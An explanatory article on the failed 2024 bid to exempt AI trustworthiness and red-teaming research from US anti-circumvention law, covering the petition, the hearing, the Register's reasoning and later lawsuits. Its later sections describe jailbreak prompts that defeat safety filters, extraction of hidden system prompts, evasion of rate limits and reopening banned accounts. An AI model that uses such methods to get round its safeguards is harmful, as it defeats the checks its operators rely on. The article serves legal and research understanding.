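# The 2024 attempt to exempt AI safety research from US anti-circumvention law

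## The law, the petition and what it asked for

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids people to bypass the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. Congress enacted it in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which also lets the Librarian of Congress lift the ban for particular uses for three years at a time, through a process called the triennial rulemaking. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for people who study bias in generative AI models, which produce text, images or sound on request. Security organizations, a policy company and a group of academics supported his request and expanded it. In October 2024 Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights and head of the US Copyright Office, recommended that the Librarian refuse. She agreed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) that the research was valuable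 and probably did not infringe copyright, but she did not accept that Section 1201 was the obstacle to it.

### What Section 1201 forbids

The law forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Under the statute, circumvention means decrypting or descrambling the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A login page clearly qualifies, because the user must enter a password to reach the work. Lawyers call such a measure a technological protection measure, or TPM, and a plainer name is "access control".

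The ban applies no matter what the person plans to do with the work. US law lets people use copyrighted works without permission in many circumstances, mostly under fair use, for purposes such as teaching, criticism and research. But a professor who wants to show film clips in class has to break the lock on the film before she can copy anything. The NYU Engelberg Center's *Unbalanced Interests* points out that this step can be illegal even when the use that follows is lawful.

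Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the statute, including ones for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. The House Commerce Committee feared that lawful uses outside the list would suffer, and the remedy was the triennial rulemaking, which the committee called a "fail-safe". The first rulemaking, in 2000, produced two exemptions; in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen. An exemption granted through the rulemaking removes liability only for the act of circumvention. It does not allow anyone to distribute circumvention tools, and contracts and other statutes still apply, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law.

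### How an exemption is won

The ninth rulemaking ran from June 2023 to October 2024. The Office received eleven petitions for new or broader exemptions, sorted them into seven classes, and opened the classes for comment in the Federal Register (2023) on 19 October 2023. Weiss's petition became Class 4, "Computer Programs: Generative AI Research." Supporters had until 22 December to file evidence, opponents had until 20 February 2024 to respond, and supporters then had until 19 March to reply.

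On 17 April, lawyers from the Office, joined by an AI adviser from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), questioned both sides of Class 4 by video for about two hours. NTIA is the Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. The statute requires the Register to consult NTIA and comment on its views, but she need not adopt them. The Office also allowed private meetings after the hearings if the parties filed a summary, and it held one on Class 4 on 14 August. NTIA sent its letter on 24 September, and the Register sent her recommendation on 18 October. The Librarian makes the final decision by issuing a rule. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) published that rule on 28 October 2024, without the Class 4 exemption.

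Proponents of an exemption must prove their case by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not. They must show that the proposed class includes at least some copyrighted works and that the intended use is probably noninfringing. The Register does not give them the benefit of the doubt where fair use is unclear. They must also show that people face a real obstacle to that use, or are likely to within three years, and that the ban on circumvention causes it.

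In weighing the obstacle the Register considers five statutory factors:

- the availability of copyrighted works for use;
- their availability for nonprofit archives, preservation and education;
- the effect of the ban on criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research;
- the effect of circumvention on the market for the works or their value;
- anything else that the Librarian considers appropriate.

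The Register could praise the research and still recommend denial because a harm, however serious, justifies an exemption only if the ban causes it. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office making the same point. She said the refusal was not a comment on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201."

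### From bias to trustworthiness

The existing exemption for security research came close to what AI researchers needed. It allows good-faith testing of computer programs for security flaws, on a device that the tester has lawfully acquired or on a system whose owner or operator has agreed to the testing. But the supporters of Class 4 worried about failures that can occur without a security flaw in the usual sense. The Hacking Policy Council, a coalition that advocates legal protection for good-faith hackers, gave the example of a tester who manipulates a model into racial or gender discrimination. HackerOne, a company that runs outside testing for software developers, pointed to AI that worsens discrimination in housing or finance.

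Few people disputed that this gap existed. Steven Englund, who spoke for one group of opponents at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), agreed that research on topics other than security presumably fell outside the existing exemption. Supporters had made the new request for that reason, but Englund took it as evidence that the request was too broad.

Weiss's petition sought permission to circumvent access controls on copyrighted generative AI models, solely to research biases and share the techniques for exposing them. It mentioned safeguards against misuse but proposed no regulatory text. Weiss filed no comment in the first round and did not appear at the hearing. His one later filing endorsed what the Hacking Policy Council, HackerOne and OpenPolicy, a policy company, had written by then.

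Their comments of December 2023 proposed a considerably broader exemption, extending its purpose from research on bias to research on other harmful or undesirable outputs. The Hacking Policy Council supplied draft language for "good-faith AI alignment research," where alignment roughly means that an AI system behaves in keeping with social norms. The exemption would now cover computer programs on any device "on which an AI system operates," instead of generative models.

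In March 2024 the Joint Academic Researchers, a group that included Kevin Klyman and the MIT doctoral student Shayne Longpre, backed this text but asked for "trustworthiness" in place of "alignment," and the Council made the change. Harley Geiger, the Council's founder, told the hearing that either word could work but that standards bodies had settled on "trustworthiness." The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) reproduces the full draft, which defines the research as good-faith testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs in an AI system." The draft also requires researchers to work in an environment designed to avoid harm and not to use the results to facilitate infringement. Because the definition includes infringement, a researcher could test whether a model reproduces copyrighted material, a test that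 copyright owners might welcome.

Morgan Reed, president of the app developers' association ACT, asked at the hearing whether the exemption would stop a company from shutting out an unknown person who attacks its system. Geiger said that companies could still suspend accounts and enforce their terms of service, and that the exemption would only protect the researcher from a later claim under Section 1201. Reed found the clarification helpful but doubted that the Copyright Office was the right place to ask for an exemption.

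The Office received two letters from elsewhere in government after the comment rounds had closed. On 15 April 2024, the Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section wrote that good-faith research on harmful AI outputs should be exempt, just as security research is. It asked the Office to make clear that the existing exemption applies to security research on AI, and to consider how to clarify or amend the exemptions to cover research into bias and other harmful or unlawful outputs. On 24 May, Senator Mark Warner urged the Office to consider expanding the security research exemption to safety flaws, including bias, and wanted clear signs for recognizing good faith in research.

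The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers cited both letters as support, and the letters did support the proposal on the merits. Englund suspected that the Justice Department had been thinking mainly of security and had not realized how broad the draft text was. Geiger made the stronger case by reading out the sentence on harmful outputs from the department's letter. But both letters focused mainly on changing the existing exemption, which nobody had petitioned for.

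### The dispute over breadth

Besides ACT, the opponents were DVD CCA, which licenses DVD encryption; AACS LA, which licenses Blu-ray encryption; and the Joint Creators, who represented the trade associations of the film, recording, video game and news industries. They doubted that the supporters had identified any real circumvention, and they thought it was too early for a rule while the Office was still studying AI and copyright. Their most concrete objection was that the class was too large.

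ACT warned of damage to "all software markets," and Reed observed that sufficiently sophisticated programmed rules sometimes pass for AI. Englund listed video games with AI features and streaming services such as Spotify and Netflix, which use AI to make recommendations. He read the draft as covering "any computer under the sun." Michael Ayers of AACS LA asked whether, if a manufacturer built an AI tool into a Blu-ray player to sharpen low-resolution films, the exemption would cover the player and perhaps even the disc in it.

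Geiger replied that the class was narrower than several existing ones. The security research exemption covers computer programs in general, and security flaws occur in all software, while his text covered only programs on machines that run AI. He called the Blu-ray player a "terrific example" of useful research, since someone ought to check whether the sharpening tool treats faces of different races differently.

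That reply is fair about the wording but weaker on evidence. David Taylor of DVD CCA recalled that security researchers had come back to the Office repeatedly with more examples before they got their current exemption. For AI in household devices, the record contained no example of anyone trying to do research and being unable to, and the best illustration was an opponent's hypothetical. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne argued that the old record on security could support the new request too, but the Register required evidence about the research at issue.

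Geiger also rejected the charge that the proposal had shifted. His own text had barely changed between December and April, but the opponents were right that it differed greatly from Weiss's petition.

The Register responded by narrowing the class to what the record supported. She included only programs that are components of the AI system, such as the web interface to a language model, and not every program on a device that runs AI. She excluded non-generative systems because the supporters had no example of research on them that Section 1201 had hampered. Longpre had called the distinction artificial and cited facial recognition, where bias is a well-known problem. She also limited the class to hosted services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, which run on the company's own servers and which people reach over the internet. The supporters' complaints about suspended accounts and usage limits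 concerned these services. Researchers can download open models such as Meta's Llama 2 and test them on their own machines, and some of the academics wrote in a paper on a safe harbor for AI evaluation that this is why independent testing concentrates on such models.

The supporters prevailed on the question of purpose. DVD CCA and AACS LA had complained that "trustworthiness" was "effectively without any limit at all." The Register pointed to a study in the record that used much the same method to test adversarial prompts across thirteen kinds of forbidden content, from hate speech to health advice. She saw enough in common to treat trustworthiness research as a single category.

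### The authorization condition

The supporters took their safeguards from existing exemptions, which created another defect in their text. Their version covered circumvention only on a lawfully acquired device or machine that runs an AI system, or on a computer or network with the authorization of its owner or operator. A security researcher who buys a device and takes it apart at home can meet that condition without asking anyone, but a researcher who tests ChatGPT needs OpenAI's permission because the system runs on OpenAI's servers.

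The Register saw that this defeated the purpose. The supporters had described research that companies had not authorized and often forbade in their terms of service. The exemption would cover only researchers who had a company's permission, and they would not need it.

HackerOne touched on one situation in which the condition might have mattered. When a business runs a copy of another company's model on its own platform, that business is the operator and could agree to a test that the copyright owner opposes. HackerOne supplied no evidence of such cases. The Register read it as complaining of the opposite problem, that model owners sometimes invite outsiders to look for bias but the businesses that deploy the models do not take part.

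NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) supported an exemption modeled largely on the one for security research. To make it usable, NTIA proposed deleting the requirements that the device be lawfully acquired and that the operator authorize the research. The Register agreed that these requirements were a problem but had "significant reservations" about removing them. Past exemptions concerned works and devices that users could already lawfully access, whereas this one would apply mainly to other people's servers, which the researchers had no legal right to enter. She mentioned the risk of abuse, the cost to the company of the computing that researchers would use, and the possible effect on free or cheap services for everyone else.

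Longpre had told the hearing that the researchers he knew paid for their accounts. This partly answers the point about cost, but it doesn't cover someone who works around a usage limit. The Register left these questions open because she had already concluded that the testing in the record probably did not involve circumvention.

NTIA asked the Register to read the existing security research exemption broadly if she would not recommend a new one. Under that reading, a biased or infringing output might itself count as a "security flaw or vulnerability," and research into it would already be lawful. The Register declined because no party had asked to expand the security research exemption, and she doubted that the record would have justified it, since the two exemptions concern different uses. The security research exemption also has the same requirement of a lawfully acquired device or the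 operator's authorization, so the broader reading would not have helped a researcher whom OpenAI had turned away.

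## The researchers' evidence that testing was being deterred

The supporters of Class 4 had to show that researchers were holding back from testing and that Section 1201 was the reason. Most of their evidence came from one group of academics. On 5 March 2024, two weeks before the deadline for replies, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI companies were discouraging outsiders from testing their products. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws, and the paper covered attacks on products already open to the public, with or without the company's agreement. Klyman was also among its 23 authors, and the Joint Academic Researchers added it to the record with their comment.

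### How companies discouraged testing

The researchers traced much of the problem to account requirements. People can use a search engine without an account, and outsiders can read many social media posts. The leading AI models required an account, and only the user who typed a prompt saw the answer. AI companies therefore had more control over who studied their products than search engines or social networks had.

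The companies' terms of service prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as getting a model past its safety filters. The companies meant these rules for abusers, but the rules applied equally to academics. A company could close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and it could also sue. Longpre and colleagues thought the risk of losing an account might be enough to deter many researchers, because they needed the same accounts for other work.

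The researchers knew of account suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most. They acknowledged that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. They withheld most of the details to protect the suspended users' anonymity, which is understandable but gave the Register little to examine.

Informal conversations with colleagues suggested other effects. Many researchers waited to see what happened to whoever went first. Some shared their results only with close contacts, and some might choose a milder subject, such as attacks that produce text instead of disturbing images. The authors admitted that their sample was skewed because they had spoken to people who chose to do safety research, not to those who had given it up. As a result, they may have understated the deterrence, but they also had no abandoned project to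 describe.

They then compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their usage policies. The authors found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Several companies already promised not to pursue people who reported security flaws, but only for traditional problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. OpenAI extended its promise to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper, though the authors still found its scope unclear.

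Some companies also ran programs that gave selected researchers access. The authors welcomed these programs but thought them a poor substitute for independent testing, because the companies chose who took part and often did not tell applicants they had been rejected.

### The two proposed commitments

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two voluntary promises, which they called safe harbors. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue a researcher who acted in good faith and followed its published rules for reporting flaws. They drafted model wording under which the company would give up any DMCA claim for circumvention, treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waive any terms of service that prohibited it. In return, the researcher would avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period,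 usually 90 days.

This promise would cover more laws than the exemption Weiss requested. But it would bind only the companies that made it and could not stop a prosecutor from bringing criminal charges.

Under the technical safe harbor, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers and would reinstate any researcher's account it had suspended by mistake. Researchers are hard to tell from abusers, since both may type the same prompt. The paper suggested that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. A company that wanted to keep the decision for itself could instead set up a transparent appeals process.

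The most important condition of the legal promise was that the company should not have the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question in their existing policies. Under such a policy, a company could decide that a researcher had not acted in good faith after she published an embarrassing result, even if she had followed every rule. The researchers behind the proposal wanted protection to depend on rules set in advance, so that someone accused of breaking them could defend her conduct in court. They argued that this would not help abusers, who would fail the same test.

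### The open letter and the hearing

The authors released an open letter with the paper, and more than 350 people had signed it by the April hearing. The journalist Lucas Mearian reported that the letter went to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Midjourney. ARVA, an organization that one of the authors belonged to, described it as a call for voluntary protections. The signatories wrote that independent evaluation was necessary and that the risk of account suspension or "legal reprisal" was deterring it.

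Supporters of Class 4 offered this letter as evidence about Section 1201, but Englund told the U.S. Copyright Office's hearing that he had searched it for any reference to circumvention or Section 1201 and found none. In his view, the letter was all about violating terms of service, and the Office could not protect anyone from liability for breaking a contract. Longpre replied that the letter left out specific statutes because it was short and written for a whole community, and that the signatories' main concern was legal liability. That is a reasonable explanation for the wording, but it doesn't show how many signatories had Section 1201 in mind.

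The Joint Academic Researchers wrote in their comment that the lack of clear protection under Section 1201 harmed good-faith research on generative AI. They added that the risk of losing an account "by itself may dissuade researchers" and that possible legal consequences under laws like Section 1201 compounded the effect.

Longpre's testimony came closest to a concrete case of deterred testing. He and others in his MIT lab had considered testing OpenAI's systems for trustworthiness. They read the terms of service and emailed the company, which never replied. They worried about legal liability if they tested in violation of the terms, and about further liability if OpenAI suspended them and they opened another account. Englund took this to mean that the lab had dropped the project because of the terms, but Longpre did not quite say that it had. He also did not say which law the researchers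 were worried about.

Reed was sorry that nobody had answered the email and suggested that better communication could solve the problem. Longpre thought this could not work for thousands of researchers when a company might have one or two people reading their requests. He added that many leading researchers had applied to the companies' access programs and never heard back. Cohen said that a business might hire HackerOne's researchers to test its own software, and they might find a flaw in another company's underlying model. Because the model's developer had not agreed to the testing, there was some concern about whether to report the flaw.

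A Copyright Office official asked why the terms of service were not the real cause of the deterrence. Geiger answered that the terms were largely irrelevant, because a company can suspend an account for any reason, even if the user has broken no rule. He was concerned about the Section 1201 claim that might follow if a researcher got around the suspension, so the supporters needed evidence that researchers feared that particular claim.

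### The Midjourney bans

The best-documented case in the record concerned Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the safe harbor paper. He found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of copyrighted images. According to VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*, he said the company first banned him within eight hours of his investigating and posting the results. Midjourney then changed its terms of service to warn that users who tried to violate intellectual property rights could face "legal action" or a permanent ban.

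Southen opened two more accounts, but Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. He put his total cost at nearly $300. He still finished the study, which he and Gary Marcus published in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024.

The Register accepted that the case provided some evidence that account controls hamper research, but she was less impressed by the evidence of cost. Longpre and colleagues had written that suspensions can quickly cost hundreds of dollars and that bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open new accounts. The U.S. Copyright Office objected that they cited no support for this and did not compare the cost with a typical research budget. The first objection is a little harsh, since Southen, one of the co-authors, had paid such costs himself. But those costs resulted from being banned, and Midjourney did not need Section 1201 to ban him.

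Even if an exemption had covered him, Midjourney could still have kept the fees and sued him for breaking the terms of service. It could also have closed all three accounts, as Geiger himself told the hearing. The exemption would have blocked only a claim that opening the new accounts circumvented an access control. Midjourney never made or threatened that claim, which would probably have failed because most district courts that have considered the question do not treat logging in with valid credentials as circumvention.

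An exemption might have mattered more to someone who read about Southen and decided against testing, though the record contained no such person. The new terms threatened "legal action" without saying what kind, and a cautious university lawyer might have taken that to include a claim under Section 1201. Even then, the exemption would have ruled out only one of several possible lawsuits, and anyone who ran the tests would still almost certainly have been banned.

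### Whether Section 1201 was the cause

The Register applied a demanding test of causation, requiring the supporters to show that researchers could lawfully gain the access they needed if not for the ban on circumvention. She concluded that they could not, because the companies controlled the hosted services and could turn researchers away regardless of Section 1201. The Joint Academic Researchers also complained that companies limited how much use a researcher could buy, changed models mid-test without announcing it, and did not always disclose which model a product was running. These complaints supported her conclusion, because an exemption from Section 1201 would not require a company to change any of this.

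She also cited the safe harbor paper against the exemption, quoting its statement that "Legal safe harbors still do not prevent account suspensions." She was right that this undercut the case for an exemption as a remedy. But the paper included the sentence to explain why researchers needed a technical safe harbor as well as a legal one, not to concede that legal protection was useless.

The rest of the evidence had the same weakness. Researchers who studied several chatbots left Baidu's Ernie out of their main experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspension, but they did not say that Section 1201 or any other legal risk had stopped them from working around the suspensions. They completed their tests on products from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble. The U.S. Copyright Office listed four more studies in which researchers had tested hosted services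 with no apparent difficulty, including one led by Daniel Kang, another author of the safe harbor paper.

The completed studies show that good-faith researchers could do this kind of work on the main commercial systems and publish it without facing a Section 1201 claim. That made it harder to argue that such a claim was a serious risk. But the completed studies can't show how many other studies researchers never started.

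The Hacking Policy Council said that researchers pointed to liability under Section 1201 as a deterrent, and it cited the safe harbor paper as support. The Register therefore examined the three pieces of evidence the paper relied on. The first was that security researchers had once needed an exemption, but they had done a different kind of research and built a different record. The second was that OpenAI had accused the *New York Times* of "hacking" ChatGPT to build its copyright lawsuit, but the Register read the court filing and found no clear link to Section 1201. The third was Weiss's own petition, but a request for an exemption cannot prove that people need one, and the Council was citing the paper in support of that same petition.

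NTIA reached the opposite conclusion from the same record. It gave weight to the academics' comment, the safe harbor paper and the open letter. It found that legal uncertainty was chilling research and that Section 1201 contributed meaningfully to the effect. It did not think the terms of service disproved this. A researcher who breaks a contract may face a small penalty, while liability under Section 1201 could be substantial. She might accept the first risk but not the second, in which case Section 1201 would be what deterred her, even though the company could also ban her.

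NTIA had a precedent for this argument. The security research exemption had once required researchers to comply with all other laws, so they could lose the exemption over a minor breach of an unrelated law and face much greater liability under Section 1201. In 2021 the Register agreed that this requirement deterred research. But the researchers in that case needed the exemption because their work could involve circumvention. If a tester of ChatGPT circumvents nothing, a breach of contract does not expose her to Section 1201 liability.

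The Register answered that the academics' statements were vague and that nobody had given a specific example of research that Section 1201 had stopped. She mentioned the comparison of penalties only in a footnote and did not answer it directly. She also did not discuss Longpre's lab when she weighed the evidence of harm, although it was the closest thing to the example she wanted. Discussing the lab probably would not have changed her mind, since Longpre had spoken of the terms of service and of legal liability in general.

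She doubted that a Section 1201 claim over this kind of testing would succeed, so she wanted either an objective reason to fear one or evidence that the fear had stopped someone. She did not insist on a lawsuit or a threatening letter. Deterrence leaves little evidence, so this standard was hard to meet, but a lab could have met it by describing a project it had abandoned and explaining, perhaps with a statement from its university's lawyers, that Section 1201 was the reason. The supporters had more than 350 signatories to ask, so they should have been able to find such a lab if the problem was common.

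### The statutory factors

The Register weighed the five statutory factors largely on the basis of her finding on causation. The first three, on the availability of works and the effect on research, counted against the exemption. She saw little evidence that Section 1201 had kept researchers away from copyrighted works, and the companies could keep excluding researchers for practical reasons.

The Register of Copyrights treated the effect on the market as neutral. The U.S. Copyright Office found no indication that owners of hosted services had relied on Section 1201 to deter this testing, so those owners had little to lose from an exemption. Opponents had warned about piracy and damage to software markets, but those warnings did not seem to apply to the narrowed class of works.

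Under the last, open-ended factor, she raised a new objection. If she granted an exemption without better evidence that Section 1201 was the cause, people might infer that similar testing outside the exemption was illegal, when it probably was not. This concern was realistic because she had narrowed the class to exclude research on non-generative systems such as facial recognition. People who tested those systems in much the same way could have concluded that they now needed an exemption too.

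## Whether account checks, rate limits and safety filters are access controls

The Register agreed with the supporters of Class 4 on copyright, finding that some components of AI systems are probably copyrighted and that the research was probably fair use. Neither finding helped the supporters, because the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that the testing in the record probably involved no circumvention.

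### Fair use and the missing work

US courts judge fair use by four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount used and the effect on the market. The Hacking Policy Council argued that testers study AI systems to find and correct flaws, that the programs are functional code, and that testers need to reproduce only small portions of it. It added that the research would not compete with AI systems and could raise their value by leading to corrections. Englund replied that the draft did not exclude commercial users, and that DVD players, streaming services and video games hold creative works.

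Many of these objections no longer applied once the class was narrowed. The Register thought it unclear whether a copyright owner could establish an infringement claim against the researchers, but found that if one could, all four fair use factors would favor the researchers. NTIA also found fair use, noting that damage to a company's reputation does not count as market harm under copyright law.

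Section 1201 protects access to a copyrighted work, so applying it requires identifying the work that a measure protects. A hosted AI system contains several programs besides the model. One displays the page where the user types, and others add hidden instructions, screen prompts and answers, or count requests. The record did not show which of these programs a rate limit or safety filter protected, or whether a tester ever accessed them. It was also unsettled whether copyright covers a generative model. Even if it does, the user of a hosted service may never access the model itself, because other programs relay the prompts and answers.

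Geiger told the hearing that he would be "frankly, shocked" if the code for the interface and the algorithm were unprotected. That did not answer the argument from DVD CCA and AACS LA that bypassing a safety filter gives a user no additional access to the underlying work. A tester who gets a chatbot to write hate speech is using the same interface and model as everyone else, and only the answer is different. The Register agreed that the record on this point was thin, but she left the question open because her other findings decided the matter.

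### Account checks

The supporters said a researcher circumvents an access control when she opens an account intending to break its terms, or opens a new one after a ban. DVD CCA and AACS LA replied that nobody in the record was trying to break password protection.

The Register accepted that a login system is an access control, so someone who hacked one could violate Section 1201. But the researchers in the record had logged in with valid credentials, and she followed the majority of district courts in concluding that this is not circumvention.

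She relied most on *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems v. Berkshire Information Systems*, which a federal court in New York decided in 2004. I.M.S. accused Berkshire of entering its e-Basket service without permission, using a password that I.M.S. had generated. The court agreed that the password system was an access control but held that Berkshire had not bypassed the system in its "gatekeeping capacity," because Berkshire had entered a valid password.

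Later courts reasoned similarly. In *Dish Network v. World Cable* (2012), the court held that Congress had not meant the law to cover people who gain access by deception. In *Channel One Russia v. Infomir* (2017), the court distinguished misusing a password from defeating an access control with one's own technology. In *iSpot.tv v. Teyfukova* (2023), the court said that circumvention requires some manipulation of the access control, and giving another person a username and password involves none.

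NTIA reached the same result but said that account requirements were probably not access controls. It reasoned mostly from the researcher's conduct, since she has an account even if the company would have refused her one had it known her plans. The Register's reasoning is more precise because it explains why hacking a login could be illegal while logging in under a new account is not.

NTIA also worried that if opening a second account after a suspension were circumvention, ordinary disputes between websites and their users could fall under Section 1201 and perhaps its criminal penalties. It compared this problem to the one in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court rejected a reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that would have made criminals of millions of people who break computer-use policies.

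The valid-credentials cases apply less clearly to a banned user. If the user has to change their email address, payment card and network address to return, one could argue that they have avoided the company's blocks, even though the company then issued them a valid login. The Register did not analyze these blocks separately from the login. She added that she was not approving the conduct, only finding it outside Section 1201.

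### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests a user can send in a given period. The Hacking Policy Council said researchers might get around one by spacing out their requests, changing their network address, or opening another account. DVD CCA and AACS LA answered that such limits did not appear to control access to AI models.

The Register agreed, because a rate limit does not require users to supply anything to gain access, only to refrain from sending more requests. She also saw spacing out requests as a way of complying with the limit, and noted that OpenAI's documentation explains how to do it.

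The claim that changing network addresses circumvents an access control was harder to dismiss. The Register cited *CouponCabin v. Savings.com* (2016), in which a website blocked all traffic from certain cloud and internet providers. The court found that the block did not effectively control access because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers. The Register applied the same reasoning to rate limits but acknowledged that the record on changing addresses was thin.

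NTIA made a better argument, that a rate limit takes effect only after the user has reached the program. The Register's distinction between acting and refraining depends partly on how one describes the limit, since a user who receives only error messages is temporarily locked out. Under NTIA's argument, that lockout might not matter, but the argument fits a program on the user's own machine better than a hosted service, where the user keeps no copy and has to reach the program again with every request.

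### Safety filters and jailbreak prompts

The supporters' third category covered everything companies do to stop a model from producing harmful output, which the Register divided into three types. Some companies run separate programs that screen prompts before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. Companies also add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, to what the user types. They also give the model further training, called alignment training, to make harmful answers less likely.

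She found that none of these measures requires information or a process to gain access. A user types a prompt and receives an answer, and a nearly infinite variety of prompts will get through. The measures also make mistakes. In one study in the record, OpenAI's filters missed 60 percent of phishing-related content even though the researchers had not tried to evade them. In another test, Nvidia's filtering toolkit blocked 97 to 99 percent of harmful requests but also 2 to 5 percent of helpful ones. People also disagree about what counts as harmful, so the line between permitted and forbidden prompts is unclear.

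The error rates are the weaker part of this argument. A measure that often fails can still be an access control, because the statutory definition depends on what the measure requires in ordinary use. The Register's point that the user needs no key is stronger.

The supporters' main example of circumvention was the jailbreak prompt, which a tester writes to get an output that the model was supposed to refuse. It has little in common with "jailbreaking" a phone, which means gaining access to the operating system to install or remove software, and which the Office has exempted in past rulemakings. The Register found no sign that an AI system processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other prompt. The filter examines it and lets it pass, and the model answers it. The tester may have defeated the filter's purpose, but has not disabled or removed the filter.

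The Register thought that attacks using seemingly random text to overcome a model's training came closest to traditional circumvention. But she doubted that they bypass the training any more than cleverly worded prompts do, or innocent prompts that accidentally produce forbidden output. If the company punishes the user, it does so because it believes the user broke the terms of service.

The statutory definition also covers people who "avoid" or "bypass" a measure, and a prompt disguised to get past a filter arguably does both. The Register's answer resembles the reasoning about passwords, in that the filter ran its check and the prompt passed. But companies issue passwords so that people can log in, and no company approves a jailbreak prompt. *Dish Network* and *Channel One*, which the Register cited only on account checks, offer better support because they treat deception as distinct from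 circumvention even when the owner never agreed to the access.

The Joint Academic Researchers also mentioned fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on her own data. They cited a study run partly on OpenAI's platform that found fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the customer doesn't intend it. The Register took this as further evidence that alignment training does not effectively control access.

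### The hidden system prompt

NTIA thought that at least some jailbreaks were circumvention. Its example was a researcher getting a model to reveal its system prompt when the model had been trained not to. The Register said only that jailbreak prompting, as the record described it, was unlikely to fall within Section 1201, and she did not analyze NTIA's example under the statute.

NTIA's example of extracting a system prompt is a good one because it identifies the work being accessed, which was missing elsewhere. The company wrote the prompt beforehand, and copyright may protect it if it is original enough. A tester who extracts it obtains an existing text that the company had withheld, rather than getting the model to write something new and offensive.

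It is harder to show that the model's training effectively controls access to the system prompt. NTIA emphasized that this safeguard may prevent a user from reaching the prompt "in the ordinary course of its operation." But the definition assumes that there is an authorized way to gain access, and a model trained to keep its instructions secret offers the user none. On a literal reading, the model is refusing a request without setting any condition for access. NTIA could reply that Congress would hardly have protected measures that let some users in but not measures that keep every user out. That reply has some force, but a court would have to go beyond the words of the definition to accept it.

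NTIA's case is stronger on whether the researcher circumvents the measure, because she obtains what the training was meant to withhold and the statute's words "avoid" and "bypass" are broad. On the Register's reading, she has sent a prompt through the ordinary channel and received an answer. The cases on deception support this reading, but they involved passwords and subscriptions, so a court could distinguish them.

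A company would have to win both points, so the Register's reading is more likely to be correct, though her brief reply didn't establish it. Even if NTIA was right, its example covered only a small part of the research. The studies in the record mainly tested whether models would produce harmful content, which does not require a copy of the system prompt.

### What courts have decided since

No court appears to have ruled on whether extracting a system prompt is circumvention, but one AI company has made a similar claim. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI service, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025, four months after the Register's recommendation. It alleged that Pathway had disguised malicious inputs as legitimate prompts to make the system reveal "sensitive and proprietary information" (OpenEvidence, 2025). The complaint included a claim under the DMCA's ban on circumvention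 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *AI trade secret case*, 2025). Pathway asked the court to dismiss that claim.

Another competitor, Doximity, then bought Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), and planned to pursue the allegations in a separate suit against Doximity. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reported that the Doximity suit had also invoked the DMCA. But a later account in Chinese, 何's *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (2026), mentions only computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment among the claims OpenEvidence went on to pursue. A judge let both sides' claims proceed in January 2026, and the companies settled that October, according to Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026). Bloomberg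 Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported that a third suit, against Veracity Health, also settled.

These suits slightly weaken the Register's view that researchers had no objective reason to fear Section 1201, because an AI company has now argued in court that prompts could circumvent an access control. But the company made that argument against competitors it accused of stealing its technology, and a university lab publishing a study of bias would be a much less likely target.

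Courts have said more about measures that keep automated programs off websites. The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of ignoring its robots.txt files, which tell automated programs not to copy certain pages. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the circumvention claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. He compared the files to a "keep off the grass" sign and held that ignoring such a request is not circumvention. OpenAI won the dismissal on a narrow reading of Section 1201 that would also help people who test its products.

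The ruling supports the Register's view that a measure must require something of the user before allowing access. It is less helpful on rate limits because they block requests, which a robots.txt file does not do. Stein distinguished a 2007 case in which a robots.txt file had actually prevented people from viewing archived pages.

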